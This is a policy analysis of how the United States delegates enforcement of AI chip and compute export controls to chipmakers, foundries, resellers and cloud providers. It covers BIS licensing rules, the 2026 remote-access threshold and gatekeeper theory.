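# Chipmakers and Cloud Providers as Enforcers of National AI Commitments

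## What is delegated, and to whom

Governments that want to limit who can use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do so mostly by limiting who can get compute, the computing power needed to train and run it. The United States, for instance, requires a licence for sales of powerful AI chips to China. Such a limit is a national AI commitment, meaning a state's promise to its own public or to other states that it will restrict who gets or uses advanced AI or the compute for it. Officials set the limit, but private firms do much of the enforcement. Chip sellers check their buyers, as do cloud providers with the customers who rent compute in data centres the providers own or operate. Delegated enforcement is the general term for a government's use of private firms to apply a rule to other parties, such as the firms' customers.

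The state makes the promise, but firms hold most of the means of keeping it: the chips, the customer records and the ability to cut a customer off. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge, could not easily take the work back. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. They judge that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap, and that the most workable checks for now rely on companies working alongside BIS. How far anyone can rely on those companies has also become a political issue. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of US chips into China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its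 chips and US export policy*, 2026).

### One chip, from design to rental

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and on packaging firms, which assemble and test them. Both know whose design they are working on and can refuse the work. A refusal is hard to get round because only a few companies can make such chips. The US government uses this position by requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how a November 2026 rule narrowed their options for rebutting the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. A foundry therefore has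 reason to learn about the designer, but it learns very little about who will eventually run the chip.

Avellar and Grunewald trace several routes that chips take from the factory to customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, seldom deal with end customers. They sell through smaller resellers scattered around the world. Each seller knows its own buyer and can refuse the order. It has the purchase order, the invoice, the shipping papers and perhaps a statement of intended use, but these papers can be false, and it knows much less about whoever its buyer sells to.

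Legal responsibility also weakens along the same route. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips, meaning to move them to a place or user the rules do not allow. They must still inquire when there are warning signs, and they may not keep themselves ignorant on purpose. Resellers abroad are also liable under US law, but Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through a foreign company's records without a formal arrangement between the two governments.

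The chip ends up in a data centre, where the operator can read its serial number and see whether it is running. If the operator is a cloud provider, its customers may never visit the data centre. Using chips in another country over a network, without possessing them, is usually called remote access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a provider can know about a customer. The provider has billing details and basic technical data on how its hardware is running, from which it could probably work out how much compute a job used and whether the job was, for example, training a very large model. It cannot see which data was used for training unless the customer shares its code and files, but it can restrict the customer's access to its hardware.

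A chip seller can refuse a customer only before the sale, whereas a cloud provider can still act while the customer is using the machine. The firms that know the users are also different from those that control the supply. A foundry could halt a whole line of chips without being able to name one user, while a cloud provider can name its renters but controls only its own machines. Some leading AI developers run their own data centres, so they have no outside provider to check them.

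### Regulator, intermediary, target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual model of regulation, which has only a rule-maker and a rule-taker. The regulator adopts a rule, the target is the party whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and the intermediary works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change it. In the chip trade, BIS is the regulator, a Chinese AI company seeking chips it is barred from obtaining is the target, and Nvidia, a reseller or a cloud provider is the intermediary. Heim and colleagues point to older examples in airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and in some cases deny them boarding, and banks, which must keep records and verify customers to stop illicit money flows.

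According to Abbott and colleagues, regulators bring in intermediaries for four capacities that they lack or could supply only at greater cost: operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. Chip and cloud firms plainly have the access and expertise, but they fall short on independence. Abbott and colleagues regard independence from the target as essential to credible monitoring, and they see a credibility problem wherever targets pay for their own audits. A chip seller is in a more awkward position than an auditor, because an auditor can charge a fee whatever the finding, while the seller earns nothing from a customer that fails the check.

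The three-party model also covers more complicated cases. Intermediaries can form chains, as when Nvidia depends on a distributor to vet the reseller that vets the final buyer. A firm can also be both an intermediary and a target. Nvidia applies US rules to its customers and is subject to those rules itself. People inside an intermediary may work against it. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Intermediaries can also influence the rules, since they often understand the trade better than officials do. Abbott and colleagues warn that an intermediary may come to dominate its regulator this way, and that a regulator may bring in an intermediary mainly to look as if it is acting.

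A commitment also has a beneficiary, the term Abbott and colleagues use for the people whom a regulation serves. For a national AI commitment, the beneficiary is the public or the foreign government that received the promise. It usually can't see the customer records or cut off a customer itself. It can read the rule, and perhaps a press release, but has to infer the rest.

### What counts as delegation

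A company that announces its compliance with export controls may only be obeying a rule about its own conduct. Microsoft had to meet cybersecurity and national-security conditions to get US export licences for shipping chips to data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to the company statement reprinted in UAE Perspectives' *Microsoft Announces $15.2 Billion Investment in the UAE* (2025). The licences covered the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips under the Biden administration and a further 60,400 in September 2025, so the conditions mattered. But so far as they concerned the security of Microsoft's own sites, Microsoft was the target, and this was ordinary two-party regulation.

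Delegated enforcement begins when a firm applies a government's rule to its customers. For example, if a data centre operator finds that a renter's parent company is in Beijing and turns the renter away because US rules require it, the operator is restraining the renter on the government's behalf.

A firm may also act on its own policy. G42, the UAE's national AI company, is piloting what it calls a Common Operating Picture, a system that cryptographically tracks work on its chips so that American partners can see who is using them. This description comes from the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, and the embassy is not a neutral judge of how well the system works. The embassy also quotes Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, who called it "a voluntary framework". Until a government makes such a system compulsory, the company can withdraw it, so it is better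 evidence of the company's intentions than of a state keeping its commitments.

One well-known arrangement falls between these categories. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Although it is called intergovernmental, the agreement is between two private companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It binds them to meet or exceed US standards in areas including export controls, physical security and customer screening (also called know-your-customer or KYC), which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Microsoft (2024) presented the agreement as a source of assurances to both governments. But a contract ordinarily binds its signatories to each other, so a government that wants to rely on one needs its own leverage over the firms, such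 as the power to refuse the next export licence.

### The commitments themselves

The promises that firms help to keep also differ in who made them and who can complain if they are broken. A state that adopts a unilateral control sets the limit by itself and owes it to its own public. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires a licence for advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions by renting in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) No other government is a party to the rule or can hold the United States to it.

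When two governments make a deal, each can ask whether the other is keeping its promises. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a partnership built around a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House, as quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, said the UAE had made "historic commitments" to align its national security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that the two governments will work together to screen customers, and that the compute is for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved providers. American companies will operate the data centres.

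This arrangement is slightly strange because the UAE promised to prevent diversion, but American firms will do much of the work. The UAE's ambassador in Washington counts the direct involvement of leading US companies as a safeguard, alongside regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The embassy says a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, and in July the United States moved the UAE into A:5, an export category for trusted partners. Both steps are evidence that the US government is satisfied, but not necessarily that the screening works.

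Rival states have no agreement on AI limits for firms to carry out. The nearest thing is an understanding that President Trump and China's President Xi reached at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This account comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. As Bessent describes it, the understanding does not limit who may own or rent compute, so it gives chipmakers and cloud providers nothing to screen for.

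Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that an earlier summit in Washington, in September, ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Such talks may lead to limits later, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks developed for export controls could help monitor those limits. For now, evidence on delegated enforcement of AI limits has to come from unilateral controls and from deals like the Emirati one.

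The American controls have the longest record, and they have been both tightened and loosened. The Biden administration imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for China in October 2022, and BIS widened the controls intermittently after that. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing with countries sorted into tiers, along with controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In October Trump discussed chip purchases with Xi in South Korea. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a second-tier chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications for the H200 and similar chips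 case by case. A compliant seller would therefore have refused a Chinese order for H200s in mid-2025 and applied for a licence to fill the same order a year later. Few Chinese orders followed the change, according to Bessent. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again by covering remote access and adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

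One view is that the firms' compliance counts as the state keeping its word, because a state that binds firms by law and punishes those that disobey acts through them much as it acts through its own officials. Another view is that it does not count, because the firms make their money from the customers they are supposed to turn away, and a state cannot take credit for restraint that it neither performs nor observes. A third view is that the firms' compliance counts only if someone independent, with no stake in the sale, has checked it.

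## What US rules require of chip sellers and data centre operators

The credit a state can take for its firms' restraint depends partly on how many decisions it leaves to them. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the US export rules that BIS writes and enforces, a firm selling AI chips abroad makes several decisions before any official sees the order. It classifies the chip, screens the buyer, looks for warning signs and asks about any it finds. Then it ships, refuses the order or applies for a licence.

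### From the order to the licence application

A seller classifies a chip mostly by calculating its total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of computing power. TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS introduced the measure in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 that puts a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class. Anyone with the datasheet can check the calculation, and a seller that is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling.

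Screening the buyer takes more judgement. The seller must check names against US government lists, chiefly the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods, and find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If either is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), the seller needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever the buyer is located. For example, it would need one to supply a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

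This headquarters test dates from November 2023, but sellers had some reason to doubt that it was still in force after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, because it was unclear how much of the earlier regime still applied. BIS guidance dated 31 May 2026 confirmed that the test had remained in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not affect the test because the test is older. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that bona fide data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips already in place.

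A company on the Entity List can also buy through an affiliate that is not listed. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to any company in which listed parties hold at least half the shares. Kharon, a firm that sells ownership data, explains that listed owners' stakes are added together, so two listed shareholders with 30% and 25% would bring a company under the rule. A significant minority stake would not trigger the rule, but BIS treated it as a warning sign that called for more investigation. BIS (2025) then suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it, and it did not affect the headquarters test.

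BIS publishes a list of warning signs, which it calls red flags. Some apply to any export: a buyer will not say what the product is for, offers cash for something companies normally finance, turns down installation and maintenance, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Guidance from May 2025 added signs specific to AI chips, such as a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips.

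A seller that sees a red flag has to inquire until it has a satisfactory explanation. If it cannot get one, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application. If there is no red flag, BIS's general guidance lets the seller rely on what the customer says about itself, unless a particular rule requires more. A smuggler with a plausible company and consistent papers can therefore pass a check that the seller carried out correctly.

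### What counts as knowledge

Under the knowledge standard, a seller's liability for a diversion depends on what the seller knew, and the regulations define knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters, "Do not self-blind." If a sales manager tells staff not to ask where a batch of servers is going, the company cannot rely on its ignorance of the destination.

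It may be hard to tell a company that avoided a question from one that never thought to ask it, because both have the same gap in their files. Investigators need other evidence, such as a message telling staff to leave the matter alone or a red flag so obvious that no competent seller could have missed it.

The standard does not protect a seller in every case. A seller that ships a controlled chip straight to China without a licence has broken the rules whatever it believed, and BIS can fine it. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors have to show that the violation was wilful. Knowledge matters most when the first sale looked lawful, with a permitted buyer in a permitted country, but the chip then went somewhere else. Liability for that sale depends on what the seller knew at the time. A seller that finds out later still takes on a duty, because the regulations forbid anyone to service, finance,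 transport or resell an item knowing that a violation has occurred with it. For example, a server builder that learns from a repair request that its machine is in Shenzhen without a licence is not allowed to repair it.

### H200s for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. These limits are close to the specifications of existing products. AMD's MI325X, for example, has a TPP of about 20,900.

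Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. An application to send the same chip to China from a third country still faces the presumption of denial. So does an application to sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, which means a Shanghai company has a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shanghai than for its Singapore office.

The applicant must show that the total processing performance it exports to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It calculates this limit separately for each product, counting from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If a company had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. As American buyers move to newer chips, US shipments of the older ones stop growing, and so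 does the quota. The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for them. The applicant supplies the figures, and BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. Its fee is the only benefit it may receive from the export. The lab picks a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and exporters that used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another lab.

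The lab is independent, but it checks only the chips. The Chinese buyer is largely responsible for checking who will use them. A buyer that rents out compute must screen its customers and keep out barred parties, including military and military-intelligence users. The American exporter obtains a description of the buyer's screening procedures and passes it to BIS, along with a list of intended remote users located in, or with a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter must also verify, "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

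The United States relies on a Chinese cloud company to keep the Chinese military off American chips, and on an American chip company to confirm that it does. The Chinese company has a commercial reason to comply, since it may want more chips, but it also answers to a government that may not want it to comply. BIS makes the final decision on the licence, but largely from information that the two companies provide. It estimates that the paperwork for a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, a general figure for the standard form that can hardly cover an investigation of a foreign cloud company's customers.

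Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a dispute in industry, the executive branch and Congress over whether these conditions are too weak or so strict that they effectively prevent sales. Some conditions could be too weak and others too strict. The volume cap and the lab test are demanding and fairly easy to verify, while a customer-screening procedure is easy to describe but hard for officials in Washington to verify.

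### Renting without buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore legally give a Chinese customer remote access to chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to that customer.

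In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The rule was modelled on the checks banks run on their customers, and would have largely delegated enforcement to the providers.

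The department had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration left office. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, and it gave the department its basis for requiring identity checks. He revoked the second, on AI, on his first day back in office in January 2025. No final rule appears to have followed, so American cloud providers have no general duty of this kind.

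### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule controls the renting of compute by regulating the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that will provide Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of compute, meaning more than 12,000,000 TPP. The requirement uses the same headquarters test as direct sales, so it also covers companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. It applies worldwide, so a sale to a data centre in Japan needs a licence if the seller knows that the operator will rent more than that amount of compute to a company from Beijing. BIS reviews these licence applications case by case.

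The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a middleman who rents to the Chinese company. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings either. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that operate as one because their network lets them pool computing power, spread jobs among themselves and keep copies of each other's data. Many cloud providers design their sites this way. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

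It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one sentence to access for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". If an operator has two unrelated Chinese customers that each use two-thirds of the threshold amount, it would exceed the threshold only if their use is combined. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

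The rule also covers changes of use after export. Suppose an operator buys chips for local hospitals and banks, and a year later leases most of them to a Chinese AI company. Even though the chips have not moved, US export law treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can need a licence just as a shipment does. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the operator or the owner, has to apply, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The chipmaker has not broken the rule if it did not know of the plan when it sold the chips.

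Operators that were already renting out more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", meaning that it could lose access to later chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, less than a month before the licence deadline.

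The rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that BIS will consider these applications case by case too, and that Singapore is discussing the rule's scope with American officials. Malaysia has required its own permits for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025.

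Under one of the two main exemptions, chips for the five countries need no destination licence if the company receiving or using them, or that company's ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption does not cover the control on remote access, so an American company would still need to check whom it serves.

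The other exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes, a Chinese company qualifies only if it uses the compute exclusively for this purpose and someone reports that use. Exclusive use is difficult for a data centre operator to certify, because chips that run a recommender system can later be used to train a language model.

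The rule, as summarised by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. That goes beyond the general guidance, which lets a seller rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag. BIS will have to decide what counts as robust, and until then firms will have to guess. They may also find it harder than usual to get an authoritative answer, since BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

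The licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it also does not appear to apply to a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify such a customer.

### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold is lower than the number suggests. Nvidia's GB200 system puts 72 chips of the Blackwell generation in one rack. Each performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. The number of chips at the threshold is then

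12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300,

or slightly more than four racks. A licence is necessary only above the threshold, so strictly speaking the 301st chip triggers it. With H200s the figure is about 760 chips. With Blackwell Ultra, a later version with a TPP of about 60,000, it is 200.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have given many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The new threshold is 1.5% of that quota.

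How much training such a cluster could do depends on a few assumptions. Suppose that the 300 chips run all year, that they train with 16-bit numbers, and that they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run job. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The total is

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

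Training with 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency would double this to about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

The cluster could repeat the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024, in a little over four months. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have made developers report a training run. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute below the threshold to train a good model of two years ago, or to adapt and run newer ones, but not to train a model that competes with the best of 2026.

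That holds for one data centre or one linked group. If a company rented 250 Blackwell chips from each of four unconnected operators, it would have 1,000 chips, and apparently none of the operators would need a licence as a result. No operator would see the other three contracts. The chips would be less useful for a single large training run than 1,000 in one building, because data would move slowly between the four sites, but they would work well for running finished models or for many smaller experiments.

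TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. An operator could rent 299 Blackwell chips to a Chinese company for three years and stay below the threshold, but renting the company 400 chips for a weekend would exceed it.

### Foundries and the designers behind them

BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) partly in response to requests for a clearer procedure. The rule gave foundries and packaging firms several ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can show that BIS has approved the designer or that the designer belongs to an authorised group. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging firm can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI chip.

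The transistor count is a sensible test to delegate to foundries, because a foundry can determine it from its own work, without relying on the designer's account of who the customers are, and BIS can in principle check the count by examining a chip. By contrast, BIS itself decides which designers to approve, and the foundry only has to look up the result.

The November rule narrowed these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, because BIS wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. More of these designers' cases will go to BIS as licence applications, and fewer will end with a foundry's own attestation. By contrast, the rule's remote access provisions mostly add to what firms must judge themselves.

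### Which decisions reach BIS

| Decision | Who makes it | When BIS learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chip's TPP is high enough for control | Seller | BIS can check the datasheet |
| Where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | Seller or operator | In an application, a report or an investigation |
| Whether the buyer has explained a red flag | Seller | In an application or an investigation |
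| Whether data centres are linked, and whether Chinese customers exceed the threshold | Operator | In an application or an investigation |
| Whether a customer runs only recommender systems | Operator or exporter | In a report |
| Whether an H200 matches its stated performance | Independent lab | In a certificate before export |
| Whether a Chinese cloud company's customers are acceptable | The Chinese company, then the exporter | In the application, from the companies' own information |
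| Whether to grant a licence | BIS and other agencies | BIS decides |

A company must first decide whether it needs a licence. If it applies for one, officials can ask for more information, attach conditions or refuse. If it decides that it does not need one, because the parent company is in Singapore or the customer uses only 290 chips, it usually sends nothing to BIS. It must keep the evidence in its own records for five years. BIS would have to ask sellers for their files to find out how many red flags they decided were not a problem last year.

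## The case for counting delegated compliance

People who would count the firms' compliance can accept that companies make most of the decisions before BIS sees anything. They still regard a refusal by Nvidia or Microsoft as part of what the state does, much like a refusal by a customs officer.

Most of the writing that supports this view is about whether delegation works, not whether a state should get credit for it. The questions are connected because a promise to restrict compute means little unless someone can carry it out. If firms can do the work better than officials, a government that uses them is arguably taking its promise more seriously than one that insists on doing the work itself and does it badly.

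### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should have legal duties as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Their proposal is mainly for overseeing companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the same roles would also help enforce a limit on who may rent compute.

A provider acts as a securer when it protects the models and data on its machines, for example by stopping a thief from copying a model's weights. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much compute and when, so that if an AI system later causes a large financial loss, investigators can find out who trained it. As a verifier, it compares those records with what the customer says. If a developer says it trained several small models, and not one large model that the law required it to report, the provider could check whether the developer's compute use fits that account.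 As an enforcer, it acts on the result. It might refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or slow a suspicious customer's work during an inquiry.

Each role depends to some extent on the one before. If intruders can use a provider's machines unnoticed, its records will be wrong. Without records, it can't check customers' claims, and without checking, it will cut off the wrong customers or none. But Heim and colleagues do not describe a strict sequence, and they want to keep verification and enforcement distinct. A provider may cut off a customer based on information from a law enforcement agency without verifying anything itself. It may also find a violation and report it to the regulator without cutting off the customer.

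When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, providers could already do some of this. They kept extensive records and routinely closed customers' accounts, although they could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code. Their security could probably stop opportunistic thieves but not expert attackers with time and money.

President Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order on which Heim and colleagues built their scheme, and American providers still have no general duty to identify their foreign customers. The four roles therefore show what a government could delegate, but they are no reason to credit the United States for work it has not asked providers to do.

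### When it makes sense to use a gatekeeper

The legal theory behind delegation is older than cloud computing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He focused on those who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to approve a company's false accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using such people and applies them to internet companies. The same conditions can also be applied to chips.

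The misconduct must be serious, and the penalties the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter it. This is largely true of Chinese companies that want barred chips. American courts can rarely reach them, and even the Entity List, one of BIS's main direct penalties against them, relies on sellers to act as gatekeepers and refuse their orders. The condition is less clearly met for smugglers inside the United States, whom prosecutors can arrest.

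Private incentives to stop the misconduct must also be missing or inadequate, since otherwise the law would add little. Chipmakers and cloud providers meet this condition because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to refuse. Critics of delegation distrust the firms because of this conflict, but under Kraakman's theory it is a reason to make them liable. The theory fits chip sellers less well than it fits some other gatekeepers, because gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct, as Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*. A chip seller can earn full price on a chip that ends up in the wrong hands, so the penalty for carelessness has to outweigh the sale.

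Kraakman's third condition is the hardest to meet. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers it could use. Chip designers come fairly close on ability. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity shipped by the main suppliers in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5%. Google, AMD and Amazon shipped most of the rest. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the count, shipped about 3%, although its share of the compute Chinese buyers can legally get must be much higher. A buyer that the American designers turn away can't easily find as much compute elsewhere.

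Resellers do much worse on this condition because there are so many of them. If one reseller in Singapore refuses a buyer, the buyer can try another the same afternoon. Cloud providers fall in between. Large clusters are scarcer than resellers, but a customer can still choose among providers in many countries.

Finally, the law must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman's types of gatekeeper include bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, and chaperones, who watch over a client during a long relationship. A chip seller is mostly a bouncer. It can look up a buyer's headquarters cheaply, but a well-built shell company will get past it. A cloud provider has a continuing relationship with its customer, so it could act as a chaperone. The cost may be tolerable, because Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to the few customers that use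 very large amounts of compute, and the number of providers running them would be far smaller than the number of banks that have to check their customers.

Whether the law induces firms to look for violations depends on the penalties. In a later article on corporate liability, Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties that the authorities reduce for firms that do compliance work. If the penalty were the same either way, a firm might decide that looking would only create evidence against itself.

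Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the American agency's monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also cited settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials and $36 million with Bosch, and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems. These cases would worry any company, but they concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and microelectronics and car software. In the AI server case he cited, prosecutors charged three individuals. The deterrent for companies that sell AI chips therefore rests partly on penalties against companies that sell other products.

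Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, which would rise with the penalties. A seller that fears a nine-figure fine may refuse a legitimate data centre in Malaysia rather than take the trouble to vet it. Supporters of delegation have to accept some wrongful refusals, and perhaps measure them, since a firm that refused every customer would look perfectly compliant.

### What BIS could do alone

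The practical argument for delegation is that the government has far too few people to replace the firms. BIS's budget was $235 million in fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. About $122 million of that went to enforcement, which had 299 positions. Kessler told Congress that these resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

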